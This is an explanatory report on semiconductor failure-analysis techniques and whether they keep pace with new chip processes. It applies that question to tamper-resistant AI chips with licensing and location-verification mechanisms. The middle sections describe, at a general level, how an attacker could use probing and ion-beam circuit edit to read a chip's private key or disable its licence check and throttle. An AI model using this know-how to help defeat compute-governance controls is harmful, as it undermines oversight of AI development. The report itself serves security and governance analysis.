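# Why failure-analysis tools keep pace with the newest chips, and what that means for tamper-resistant AI chips

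## What failure analysis is and why its tools also serve an attacker

Failure analysis means finding out where and why a computer chip fails. Engineers test the chip electrically, watch its circuits while it runs, take it apart layer by layer and make images of what they find, sometimes down to individual atoms. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, use failure analysis to improve their processes. Chip designers use it to correct their products and to agree with the foundry on where a fault came from.

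Engineers use failure-analysis equipment to trace faulty signals in finished chips. Because it can reach almost any point inside a chip, an attacker can also use it to read a secret key or disable a protective circuit. This now matters for AI governance because some researchers propose AI chips with built-in functions that report, limit or license their use, and the owner of such a chip may have strong reasons to tamper with it. One hope is that the circuits of a modern chip are too small to tamper with, but that depends on whether failure-analysis tools keep up with each new generation of chips.

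### The parts of a chip

A logic chip, the kind that computes rather than stores data, is a small rectangle of silicon, or die, cut from a larger disc. Its transistors, the switches that do the computing, lie in a very thin layer at one face of the silicon. In each transistor, a gate controls whether current flows between two other terminals, the source and the drain. Layers of metal wiring sit above the transistors, separated by insulator and joined by short vertical plugs. The lowest wires are the finest because they connect to individual transistors. Higher layers are thicker and carry signals over longer distances, and the top ones traditionally bring in power. Intel's 18A manufacturing process has 10 to 16 wiring layers on this side, depending on the version, according to Wccftech.

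The rest of the silicon lies below the transistors and is several hundred micrometres thick unless someone has ground it thinner. It does little except hold the die together. Engineers call the wired face the frontside and the opposite face the backside. Silicon blocks visible light but transmits infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), a paper on optical attacks, lists three failure-analysis techniques that depend on this transparency.

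In older packages the die lies face up, and thin wires run from its edges to the pins. Powerful processors instead use flip-chip mounting, in which the manufacturer turns the die over and solders its top wiring layer to the package through many small bumps. The backside then faces up, towards the heat sink. Removing the heat sink and the metal lid exposes bare silicon, with the transistors behind it and no wiring in the way. AI chips are more complicated because one package usually holds several dies, for computing and for memory, on a shared slab of wiring.

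The newest processes put metal where an infrared microscope used to look in through the back of the die. Intel's 18A process, for example, moves the power wiring to the back and leaves the front for signals, an arrangement called backside power delivery (Intel, 2026). Intel already manufactures 18A in high volume.

### Node names and real dimensions

Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or process node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm. (A nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre.) These names are now labels rather than measurements. When Intel introduced a new naming scheme in 2021, it said that node names had stopped matching the length of the transistor gate in 1997. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the mismatch later, to around the 22 and 28 nm generation, and adds that the dimensions of a "2 nm" process can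 differ between three manufacturers.

A probing or editing tool has to cope with the chip's pitch, the distance from one wire or gate to the next. The gate pitch is the spacing of neighbouring transistors along a row, and the pitch of the lowest metal layer is the spacing of the finest wires. A wire fills roughly half its pitch, and the gap beside it fills the rest.

TSMC, the largest foundry, publishes few dimensions. For its 5 nm process, N5, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* therefore relied on electron-microscope images of an Apple A15 processor, which gave a gate pitch of 51 nm and were consistent with a lowest-metal pitch of 28 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) takes its figures for the 3 nm process N3E from TSMC's own conference paper. In *IEDM 2025*, the TechInsights analyst Scotten Jones (2025) complained that TSMC's paper on its 2 nm process contained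 no pitches. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gives dimensions for Intel's 18A, a process of the same class, including a gate pitch of 50 nm. Intel itself gave the same gate pitch in June 2026.

| Process | Gate pitch | Finest metal pitch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 (7 nm) | 57 nm | 40 nm | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N5 (5 nm) | 51 nm | 28 nm | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N3E (3 nm) | 48 nm | 23 nm | WikiChip Fuse |
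| Intel 3 | 50 nm | 30 nm | Tom's Hardware |
| Intel 18A (2 nm class) | 50 nm | 32 nm | Tom's Hardware |

Chip features shrink less than the names of manufacturing processes suggest, so an attacker who moves from a "5 nm" chip to a "2 nm" one does not face features less than half the size. From N7 to N3E, the number in the name fell by more than half, but the gate pitch shrank by 16 per cent and the metal pitch by a little over 40 per cent. Intel's finest wires became coarser between Intel 3 and 18A, because moving the power wiring to the back left more room for signals on the front. Fast chips can be looser still. The high-performance version of N5, for example, has a gate pitch of 57 nm, no tighter than the dense version of N7. According to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*, the first products of the 2 nm class were not AI data-centre chips.

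### How engineers track down a fault

Suppose a new processor gives a wrong answer in one test out of thousands. Writing in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis in 2023, Chuan Zhang of Nvidia divided the search for the cause of such failures into two stages. Fault isolation narrows the fault to a small area of the die, and the second stage finds the defective structure and explains the defect.

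Failure analysis begins with an electrical test. An automatic tester feeds the chip long patterns of ones and zeros and compares the output with the correct output. Most chips contain extra test wiring, called the scan path, that links their storage elements into chains. This lets the tester load a state, run the chip for one step and shift the result out. Diagnosis software then uses the failing patterns to list the gates and wires that may be faulty.

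The list is often too long to act on, so engineers look for the fault while the chip runs. The wiring blocks their view from the front, so they look through the back. Photon emission microscopy uses a sensitive camera to record the faint infrared light from leaking or switching transistors. In laser stimulation, a laser scans the die, disturbing each spot in turn, while the tester watches for a change in the current or the test result. In optical probing, or laser voltage probing, engineers aim a laser at a transistor and read its switching from the reflected light. Photon emission works best where a high steady current flows, and laser stimulation needs a quiet power supply, so *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* treats optical probing as the most promising of the three for an attacker. A solid immersion lens pressed against the silicon gives any of these microscopes a finer focus.

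Optical methods can locate a defect to within hundreds of nanometres, according to Kirby and Gu's *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* (2024). At N5's gate pitch, a spot 300 nm across covers about six gates in a row. Kirby and Gu, who both work for Thermo Fisher Scientific, a seller of electron-beam probers, wrote that electron-beam probing is about ten times more precise and can narrow the search to a few transistors. During electron-beam probing, the chip sits in a vacuum chamber, powered and connected to the tester, and the voltage at each point changes the signal that comes back from the beam.

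Engineers prepare the sample before and between these steps. They remove heat sinks and lids, and for the highest-resolution methods they thin the silicon to almost nothing while keeping the chip working. To reach the lower wiring, they use a focused ion beam, a beam of charged atoms that mills away material at nanometre scale. Kirby and Gu show a 5 nm chip that a xenon ion beam had stripped from its tenth metal layer down to the transistor contacts. The operator could tell which layer the beam had reached from the electrical current through the sample stage, which rose and fell as the beam passed through alternating metal and insulator.

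Once the layers above are gone, engineers can use nanoprobing, which means placing several very fine needles on the terminals of a single transistor, or on the two ends of a wire, and measuring how it conducts. If a transistor behaves oddly, they cut a slice through it, a few tens of nanometres thick, and examine it in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the sample and can show individual atoms and identify the elements present. The image usually shows the cause, such as a gap in a wire or a speck of metal where insulator should be.

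Sometimes a chip is manufactured correctly but its design is wrong. Correcting the design requires new masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) and a long wait for new chips, so engineers first try the correction on a chip they already have, a technique called circuit edit. They use a focused ion beam to cut a hole down to a wire and sever it. With a suitable gas in the chamber, the same beam can deposit metal to join two separate wires. The security-chip vendor Rambus estimates that most companies that have built a chip in the past 30 years have probably done some circuit editing.

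### The same steps in an attacker's hands

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and works on the circuit itself. The attacker has to find the right circuit among billions of transistors, read a signal or a stored secret, and change a connection. Each of these corresponds to a step in debugging a chip.

An attacker can locate a circuit much like an engineer isolates a fault. The engineer runs the failing test repeatedly and looks for the spot that behaves differently. The attacker can repeat the operation that uses a key and look for the transistors that switch in step with it. The engineer has the design files, but the attacker may have to rebuild them by stripping spare chips, photographing every layer and using software to reconstruct the circuit. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* treats this as routine work for commercial laboratories. Attackers can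 rent the equipment and buy the software, but people with the skill are scarce.

The attacker uses the probing tools for reading. Christian Boit and Philipp Scholz, failure-analysis researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, wrote in a 2016 editorial in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that many techniques for finding a failing spot also show the logic states of working circuits. The attacker uses circuit edit for the third operation. Boit and Scholz wrote that an operator can cut and join the right wires to force ones and zeros into memory cells, and so copy an access code into another device. Rambus adds that an attacker can use the ion beam to disconnect a chip's tamper alarm, and that designers can do little to prevent this because an edit is in effect one more manufacturing step.

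Some of these tools are less useful to an attacker than others. Nanoprobing and transmission electron microscopy destroy the chip as a working device. That is acceptable to an engineer with a tray of failed parts, or to an attacker who only wants to map a design. It is a serious obstacle when each chip has its own key and the key is lost from memory when the power goes off, because the attacker then has only one sample and must keep it running. Keys in permanent memory are more exposed. Rambus describes attacks that use a scanning electron microscope to sense the contents of flash memory directly.

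The newest tools cost millions of dollars, but attackers don't have to buy them. Boit and Scholz pointed to commercial laboratories that rent out theirs by the hour and to universities with fairly open access. Anderson puts the rental of a focused ion beam at about a hundred dollars an hour, though that figure doesn't show what the newest machines cost to rent. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson considers the scheme dated because the outsiders now rent the same equipment the organisations use. European evaluators who certify smartcards use a finer scale, set out in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples and equipment it requires. Feature size is not a separate factor, and it affects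 the score only to the extent that it lengthens the work or calls for a better tool.

### What a governed AI chip would have to protect

The most concrete list of targets is in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. One is location verification, in which a chip signs its replies to distant servers with a private key, and the servers estimate its location from the delay. Another is offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a set amount of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another licence.

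| Part of the chip | Purpose | What tampering would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Signs the chip's reports | A copy in another device can answer from a permitted location |
| Licence provider's public key | Tells genuine licences from forged ones | With a different key in its place, the owner can issue licences |
| Device ID | Ties a licence to one chip | One licence can serve many chips |
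| Licence-number counter | Rejects licences from earlier periods | Old licences work again |
| Usage meter | Counts the work done, for example in clock cycles | The licence never runs out |
| Licence check and throttle | Slows or stops an unlicensed chip | The chip runs at full speed with no licence |

Only the private key has to stay secret, so an attacker just needs to read it. The other five can be public but must stay unaltered. To defeat them, an attacker has to change a stored number, or perhaps a single wire that carries the result of the licence check to the rest of the chip.

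Most chip security protects a device's user against outsiders, but with tamper-resistant AI chips, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the user may be the attacker. That user has the chip in hand, can take as long as needed, and in a large data centre owns thousands more of the same design to practise on. In the most hostile setting they consider, the attacker spends heavily and does not mind if others find out.

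O'Gara and colleagues expect smaller features and additional wiring layers to make a particular security circuit harder to find and hit, but they also observe that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the failure-analysis methods the industry requires are also available to attackers. Boit and Scholz estimated in 2016 that an ordinary infrared microscope could distinguish single transistors only on chips of the 120 nm generation or older, so the move to 90 nm and below seemed to offer some protection. They did not expect this protection to last, because solid immersion lenses and other new tools were already on the way.

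Small features alone would protect the key, the counter and the licence check only if they were too small for the tools that the chip's own maker uses to get it working.

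## Why a foundry cannot ship a process it cannot debug

According to Rambus, a chipmaker cannot bring a leading-edge chip with ten billion transistors to market without leading-edge failure-analysis equipment. Rambus sells protection against tampering, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the economics of chip manufacturing support its claim. A new process produces many faulty chips at first. Before a foundry can sell the process, engineers have to find and remove the main causes of the faults, which requires instruments that work on the new structures.

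### Yield and the size of the die

Foundries print many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and processing a wafer costs about the same whether or not the dies work. The yield is the share that do. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* gives the simplest model:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Here Y is the yield, A is the die area in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula holds when defects land independently and at random. A die then has A·D fatal defects on average, and exp(−A·D) is the probability that it has none.

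AI chips have very large dies. Nvidia gives the H100's area as 814 mm² (8.14 cm²), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*. At 0.5 defects per cm², which could describe a process still in development, a die that size has about four defects on average and the yield is about 2 per cent. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is about 44 per cent. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips, puts TSMC's 5 nm process at about 0.1 defects per cm² and counts 72 H100-sized dies on a wafer.

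| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8.14 cm² die | Flawless large dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 32 |

Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 gives the foundry 1.5 times as many working small dies and about 26 times as many working large ones.

The total defect density is the sum of the densities from each cause, so engineers reduce it one cause at a time. Suppose that badly formed contacts account for 0.1 of the 0.5 defects per cm². Fixing them multiplies the yield by exp(0.1·A), which is 1.1 for the small die and almost 2.3 for the large one. A month's delay in finding that problem in the laboratory is therefore more expensive for a company that sells large chips.

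The simple formula exaggerates this effect. Real defects cluster, so some dies collect several while their neighbours escape, and *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* finds the formula's predictions for large chips "badly pessimistic". Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model for chips built from one or several dies, instead use

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. For a 7 nm process, *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives an α of 10 and a defect density of 0.09 per cm². With that α, the large die's yield rises from 3 to 46 per cent as the density falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With an α of 3 it rises from 8 to 49 per cent, a sixfold gain. The small die still gains less than half.

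Manufacturers also sell dies with defects. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*, the full H100 design has 144 blocks of computing cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on. A chip with a defect in one block can therefore still be sold, so the share of saleable dies is higher than the table suggests. Spare blocks don't help against a defect in circuits that the whole chip shares, or against a fault that recurs in every block. In Feng and Ma's model, which has no spare blocks, defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of a single 800 mm² die at 5 nm.

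### New designs, new masks and failures in use

A foundry whose process works well can still produce bad chips, because a new design may contain mistakes or shapes that the process prints poorly. Engineers look for these problems in first silicon, the first chips made from a design. A permanent fix requires new masks, and Feng and Ma treat a full set as a fixed cost of each design, regardless of die size. If engineers guess the cause wrong, they pay for new masks and wait for chips that still have the fault.

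Nvidia went through this in 2024 with Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. It had already shipped samples to customers when it changed a mask "to improve production yield", as its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, put it (quoted in Fierce Sensors). The chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip had needed no functional changes. The design worked, but too few of the chips produced were good. According to Fortune (2024), Nvidia still expected to ship in the fourth quarter, at the late end of the range it had announced.

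Some defects get past the factory's tests. A particle may narrow a wire without cutting it, and the wire then fails after months of use. In modelling published by Semiconductor Digest for designs from 28 nm to 7 nm, the smallest defect that could cut halfway through a wire was 50 to 75 per cent of the size of the smallest one that would sever it. Engineers therefore have to find smaller defects to make chips reliable than to make them pass the first test.

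When a chip fails in a customer's machine, its maker has to find out whether the die, the package or the circuit board is at fault, and whether other chips will fail the same way. Slides by Nvidia vice-president James Chambers in *Failure Analysis in the AI Era* show one such search, on a board carrying one of the company's processor pairs. Engineers sent a very short electrical pulse along the faulty signal's path, timed the reflections and compared them with those from a good board. The break was near the joint between the board and the processor, so nobody had to open the die. Large AI systems make these searches harder because a signal may cross several dies and boards.

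### Preparing the tools for a new process

Foundries start looking for defects years before they make products in volume. Intel, for example, plans volume production on its 14A process for 2028. In August 2026 its finance chief was already reporting that defects were falling faster than on any of its processes since 22 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. The article warns that Intel may count defects differently than it did in 2010. Foundries fill early wafers with test chips, which hold memory arrays and long chains of wires and contacts. Faults in these structures are relatively easy to locate, since a memory test gives the address of every bad cell. The laboratory can also try out its instruments on these wafers.

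Chip companies do much of the development themselves. Nvidia owns no foundry but has its own failure-analysis laboratory, and Chambers lists methods that Nvidia staff have presented at conferences since 2019. In one method, they ground a chip to within about 100 micrometres of the suspect area, cut the rest of the way with an ion beam at a low angle, and probed the exposed transistors from the side.

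These methods rarely stay within one company. Ryan Ross, who runs an analysis laboratory at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described the older pattern in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2019). Chip companies looked for solutions internally, often with equipment vendors, industry consortia or universities, then published many of the ideas, patented them or spun them off into small firms, whose products anyone in the field could buy. This helps chipmakers, because a vendor with many customers can spread the cost of a new instrument, but it also helps attackers who rent laboratory time.

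The industry also plans for the tools collectively. In the 1990s Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, drew up a failure-analysis roadmap. *The Sematech failure analysis roadmap* described the industry's plan for future chips as the "primary driver" of what the tools would have to do. The Electronic Device Failure Analysis Society, a professional body within ASM International, now runs the planning effort. The field is small. The society's main conference drew 715 people from 20 countries in 2025, according to *ISTFA 2025 and the Next Era of Failure Analysis* (Parente, 2026).

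In its first attempt at a roadmap, in November 2018, the society asked the conference's session chairs to rank the problems in their specialities and passed the lists to leading vendors. Serrels admitted in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap* in 2021 that the result had too little detail and failed to win over the wider community. In 2020 the board approved a new structure with three councils, for dies, packages and longer-term needs. The die council has one group for fault isolation and another for the work that follows it.

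Chip companies supply many of the members. Lesly Endrinal of Google and Szu Huat Goh of Qualcomm led the fault-isolation group in 2023, and the members they listed in Electronic Device Failure Analysis included engineers from Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Microsoft. Another listed member, Christian Boit, had warned in 2016 that the same techniques expose chips to attack. By late 2025 the roadmap had more than 50 volunteers from over 30 companies and other organisations, and equipment makers had seats on the councils for the first time, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025).

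The councils identify what current tools cannot do, or will soon be unable to do, and work with equipment makers and academic laboratories on solutions (Serrels, 2022). The fault-isolation group looks five years ahead, according to *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2023). The council for longer-term needs considers technologies three to ten years away. The roadmap now runs on a three-year cycle, with two years for refining the list of gaps and one for solutions, according to Richardson (2026), in *EDFAS Board of Directors Report*. Toolmakers therefore learn of a new transistor or wiring scheme well before it reaches customers, though the councils' volunteers can't oblige anyone to build what they ask for.

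### Effort without a guarantee

Commercial pressure makes people work on the problem but doesn't guarantee that they solve it on time. Intel launched its 14 nm process in 2014 and first forecast 10 nm for late 2016. It then moved the date to 2018 and later to late 2019, delays that Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2018) linked to widely reported yield problems. The episode shows that a rich company with strong reasons to hurry can still be delayed for years. It doesn't prove that Intel's instruments failed, because engineers can know exactly why a wire breaks and still lack a way to make it properly.

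Failure analysis also often starts late. In 2022, Antoniou wrote in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap* that when companies develop a new process, the means of finding its defects are "generally an afterthought". A year later, Antoniou and Brendan Foran described a cycle in which each node demands more of the tools, and reported that some gaps on the long-term roadmap had no known solution. Both articles argue for more attention to the field and are by people who work in it, so they may be too pessimistic.

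*Failure Analysis in Transition* (Kottur, Takia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about a hundred practitioners and found similar worries. Several respondents wrote that traditional failure analysis was becoming too slow and too costly, and sometimes could not establish the true cause of a failure in highly integrated systems. Asked which new architecture was hardest to analyse, 54 per cent chose hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies directly through tiny copper pads. Another 24 per cent chose gate-all-around transistors, and 14 per cent chose backside power. The sample is weighted towards packaging, and only 35 per cent of respondents worked with advanced logic chips, so the ranking is weak evidence of which transistors are hardest to probe. But it does suggest that shrinking features are only part of what makes faults hard to find.

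Funding for failure-analysis tools is less secure than the size of the chip industry implies. Ross wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that by 2019 as few as three companies owned factories for the most advanced logic chips. Many other chip companies had shrunk or closed their laboratories and relied on the foundry, and equipment vendors had merged. Ross expected less money for research and higher prices for new instruments, though this was an estimate, not a measurement. Fewer buyers could also mean fewer machines for an attacker to rent.

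Foundries can get some of their answers from diagnosis software, without probing the chip. Siemens, which sells such software, advertises in *Scan diagnosis* that it can cut the time failure and yield analysis take by up to 90 per cent, a best-case figure. Endrinal and Goh pointed out that diagnosis becomes less precise when designers compress test data to save time on the tester, and that some newer test circuits stop engineers from changing or repeating a test pattern while they watch the chip.

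Engineers usually run diagnosis software first and then probe the chip. *Root Cause Analysis and Correction of Single Metal Contact Open-Induced Scan Chain Failure* describes a 90 nm chip with a yield of about 34 per cent, where most of the bad dies failed the scan chain test. Software narrowed the search to one suspect circuit path but couldn't identify the defect itself. Engineers then polished a die down to the fifth level of vertical plugs, placed a probe there and scanned the area with an electron beam, which can show where a conducting path stops. They found a single metal contact that had failed to connect. Microscope images alone may not be enough either, since Antoniou and Foran report that, by some accounts, more than half of today's defects don't show up in ordinary imaging.

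A foundry also needs far less access than an attacker might. At a yield of 44 per cent, about 40 of the 72 large dies on each wafer are defective. Engineers can pick the ones whose faults are easy to reach, and can ruin several and still learn what is wrong with the process, so a technique that works once in five attempts is useful to them. An attacker who wants the key in one particular chip may have only one attempt, at a spot that the chip's designer chose.

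Production volume also helps the foundry. TSMC's N2 process was the company's first to use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current's path. Two quarters before mass production, it still had fewer defects than N3, N5 or N7 at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC says that defects fall mainly because of high production volume and a wide variety of products, since more wafers and more designs expose each problem sooner. Part of the improvement may therefore come from comparing test results across thousands of dies, which does not help someone trying to read a key.

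Intel's 18A is the hardest recent test, because its backside power wiring blocks the light that fault isolation had relied on for over 20 years. Intel's finance chief conceded that the delays came partly from attempting too large a step, and said that the company had since improved the yield month by month (TechNews, *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利*, 2026). The yield had reached 70 per cent by November, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). By the simple formula, that corresponds to 0.36 defects per cm² if the die is 1 cm², but 0.04 if it is the size of the H100. Either way, Intel found enough of the faults to manufacture in volume, though one cannot tell from the yield how many it found by probing transistors and how many from test data.

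Chip designers can make up for some of the lost access. Chambers wants the new methods to match and then beat the optical ones in success rate and speed, and asks designers to help by routing internal signals to places a probe can reach. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026) reported that the society made "Design for Analysis" the theme of its 2026 conference. Designers of a governed AI chip could leave such access points out of the circuits that hold its key or check its licence, but those circuits would then be harder to debug.

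## From needles and electron beams to light through the back of the chip, 1980s to 2000s

Before backside power delivery, other changes in chip manufacturing had also defeated the tools engineers were using. In the 1980s wires became too fine for the needles that engineers used to read signals. In the late 1990s manufacturers began to mount their most complex chips upside down, which hid the wiring from the electron beams that had replaced the needles. Both times engineers switched to tools that relied on a different physical effect.

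### Needles and electron beams

To read a signal inside a chip, engineers used to lower a fine tungsten needle onto the wire while watching through an optical microscope. Once wires were 2 µm wide or less, the needles were far too big. According to *Voltage Measurement by Electron-Beam Probing*, they typically did substantial damage to the chip's surface. They also put an extra electrical load on the wire, which could delay the signal or make the chip malfunction, so engineers who measured a delay could not be sure whether the needle had caused it.

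An electron beam can detect a wire's voltage without touching the wire. The beam knocks slow electrons out of the metal, and a detector collects them. A wire at a positive voltage pulls some of these electrons back, so it looks darker than a wire at zero volts. This effect, called voltage contrast, shows whether each wire carries a one or a zero.

Chips switch too fast for the detector to follow, so the instrument works like a stroboscope. The tester repeats a test pattern many times, and the beam flashes on for a fraction of a nanosecond at the same moment in each repetition. The instrument averages out the noise, then moves the flash slightly later and starts again, until it has traced the whole waveform. In the 1990s, Schlumberger's electron-beam probers could measure signals of up to about 6 GHz this way.

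Thermo Fisher's *A History of Semiconductor Engineering and Electron Microscopy, 40 Years Young* shows a component for voltage-contrast imaging made for Intel in 1984. According to Electronic Design's *Bringing Mechanical Probing Out of the Stone Age*, integrated electron-beam probers reached the market in 1987, and some people then predicted the end of mechanical probing, but engineers kept using it. The same article describes a needle prober combined with a focused ion beam system, which made up for the limits of the optical microscope and let engineers probe wires narrower than 1 µm. Today's nanoprobing descends from the needle method.

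### How flip-chip mounting hid the wiring

Electron-beam probers read the wires at the top of a chip, but flip-chip mounting turns those wires face down against the package. Manufacturers wanted the mounting because it made products thinner and lighter, allowed more connections on a smaller chip, sped up signals and improved cooling (Barton, Cole and Bernhard-Höfer, 2007, *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques Seminar*). Chipmakers were not going to give up these benefits to make debugging easier.

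Vallett (1996) warned in *An overview of CMOS VLSI failure analysis* that flip-chip packages would make electron-beam testing and other frontside methods obsolete. Vallett discussed two solutions, diagnosis software and instruments that work from the back of the die, and the industry adopted both. Wilhite, Pabbisetty and colleagues (1998) reported in *Failure Analysis of Advanced Microprocessors through Backside Approaches* that conventional techniques no longer worked on flip-chip packages, and described how they had modified the techniques to work from the backside.

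Engineers could not simply use an electron beam from the back of the chip. They can grind a die down to between 50 and 100 µm fairly safely, according to *Physical IC debug* (Boit, Schlangen and colleagues, 2008), but electrons penetrate only a tiny fraction of that distance. To use the beam from the back, engineers had to dig a hole to each wire with a focused ion beam. Barton and colleagues called this "tedious but doable" and preferred light, which needs little preparation.

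### Why infrared light passes through silicon

Light comes in packets called photons. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres. Silicon absorbs photons with enough energy to free an electron from the bonds between its atoms. This takes about 1.12 electronvolts, silicon's band gap, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 1.107 µm. Photons with longer wavelengths have too little energy and pass through.

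Silicon becomes transparent gradually as the wavelength increases. It absorbs photons with slightly more energy than the band gap weakly, because they can free an electron only with the help of a vibration in the crystal. This is why a common laser wavelength, 1.064 µm (1064 nm), is still useful, and why sources put the start of transparency anywhere between 1 and 1.1 µm.

Some light is lost even so. Barton and colleagues give the share that gets through as

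T = (1 − R)² · exp(−α·d)

Here R is the share of light that each surface reflects, about 30 per cent, d is the thickness of the silicon, and α measures how strongly the silicon absorbs light. Even with no absorption, the two surfaces reflect about half the light. Manufacturers add impurities to silicon to make it conduct, and the free charges from these impurities absorb infrared light. Thinning the die reduces this absorption. Engineers also have to polish the surface until its roughness is below about 5 nm, because a rougher surface scatters the light and blurs the image.

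### Photon emission

Transistors give off faint light. When a strong electric field accelerates electrons through a transistor, some of them lose energy by emitting photons. Light also appears where free electrons fall back into the gaps they left, for example in a junction that conducts when it should not. A transistor with a broken gate insulator may therefore glow steadily, and a camera can find it. In examples from Barton and colleagues, the camera needed a 1.5-second exposure to capture one broken gate and a 200-second exposure to capture a defect through a full-thickness die.

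Most of this light is infrared, which ordinary silicon cameras detect poorly. Infrared cameras, including a type used on the Hubble Space Telescope in 1997, produced comparable images with exposures up to 1,000 times shorter.

Healthy transistors emit light too, but only while they switch. Laser Focus World's *Light enables passive testing of CMOS chips* puts each flash at 10 to 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Jeffrey Kash and James Tsang of IBM used these flashes to time circuits. Their method, picosecond imaging circuit analysis, records where and when each photon arrives while the chip repeats a test pattern. Each switching event produces few photons, but over many repetitions they show when every transistor in view switches. Semiconductor Digest reported that the two had imaged an IBM mainframe processor with more than 7 million transistors through its back, after thinning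 the silicon to 200 µm.

IBM invented the method in 1996 and used it on its processors from then on, according to Mc Manus and Song's *Picosecond imaging circuit analysis of ULSI microprocessors* (2002). By 2002 it could time events to about 20 picoseconds. The light gets weaker as the supply voltage falls, which worried users as chips moved towards 1 volt. Tsang, Kash and Fischetti's *Hot-Carrier Distribution Functions and Hot-Luminescence Intensities at Energies Above 1eV* predicted that the light would stay near its existing level for several years. But *Integrated Circuit Super-Resolution Failure Analysis with Solid Immersion Lenses*, by Vigil, Lu and colleagues (2014), later reported that weaker emission and longer wavelengths made the technique increasingly difficult on 22 and 14 nm chips.

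### Laser stimulation

In laser stimulation, how the light disturbs the circuit depends on its wavelength. Photons at 1064 nm have just enough energy to free electrons in the silicon, which creates extra current that affects nearby transistors. Photons at about 1300 nm have too little energy for that, so the laser only heats the spot it strikes.

*Laser Scans Circuits for Flaws* describes the first kind. The engineer holds the supply current constant and scans a 1064 nm laser across the back of the chip. Defective circuits react to the light differently from good ones, which changes the supply voltage, and software plots the changes as an image. Edward Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed this method, light-induced voltage alteration, in the mid-1990s. It can also show which transistors are on, so it can reveal stored data.

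Heat helps find faults in the wiring. A short circuit changes resistance as it warms, which alters the power the chip draws. A broken wire produces a small voltage when one part of it is hotter than the rest, and that voltage disturbs the transistors connected to the wire. Barton and colleagues used a 120 milliwatt laser that raised the local temperature by up to about 120 °C and located faults to about 1.3 µm. In one memory chip they found a short caused by a particle under a metal wire, which was invisible in an ordinary image. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's new integrated circuit failure analysis technique is fastest ever* presents the heating method, which works from either side of the chip, as a response to chips with up to seven metal layers and to flip-chip packages.

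Engineers can also stimulate a running chip by scanning the laser over it. They first choose a temperature, voltage or clock speed at which the chip only just passes its test. If the test then fails when the laser reaches a certain spot, the weak transistor or connection is probably there. This method finds faults that appear only under some conditions.

### Optical probing

Optical probing came closest to replacing the electron beam, because it can record the waveform at a chosen transistor. Laser light enters through the back of the chip, passes through the transistor region, reflects off the structures behind it and returns to a detector. When the transistor switches, the number of free charges in it changes, which changes how strongly the silicon absorbs and bends the light. As a result, the reflected beam brightens or dims by a few parts per million.

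That signal is too weak to read in one pass, so the tester repeats the pattern and the instrument averages the results. In Barton and colleagues' system, the laser emits pulses of about 35 picoseconds, and each pulse samples the waveform as the electron beam's flashes did. Boit and colleagues note that the signal rises and falls in proportion to the voltage, which makes the waveform easy to interpret. Engineers first attributed the effect to electric fields in the transistor, but Boit's group reproduced the measurements by simulating the movement of free charges.

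An engineer can hold the laser on one transistor to record its waveform. In a later variant, the engineer scans the laser across an area and filters the reflected light for a single frequency, producing an image of only the transistors that switch at that frequency. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* explains that an attacker can find a circuit in the same way by making it switch at a known frequency.

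Researchers at Stanford University did early work on the method in silicon in the 1980s, but the commercial instrument arrived with flip-chip packages. Schlumberger launched its IDS 2000 in October 1998, priced from $1.9 million, according to *Diagnostic System Probes Flip-Chip Devices Through Silicon* (1998). The company aimed it at 0.18 µm chips, the newest at the time, and said its bandwidth was more than 10 GHz. *Laser voltage probe (LVP)* (Yee, Paniccia and colleagues, 1999) described the technique at Intel. A successor to the IDS 2000, the IDS 2500, was out by early 2001, according to *Next-generation Laser Probe System for flip chips* (2001).

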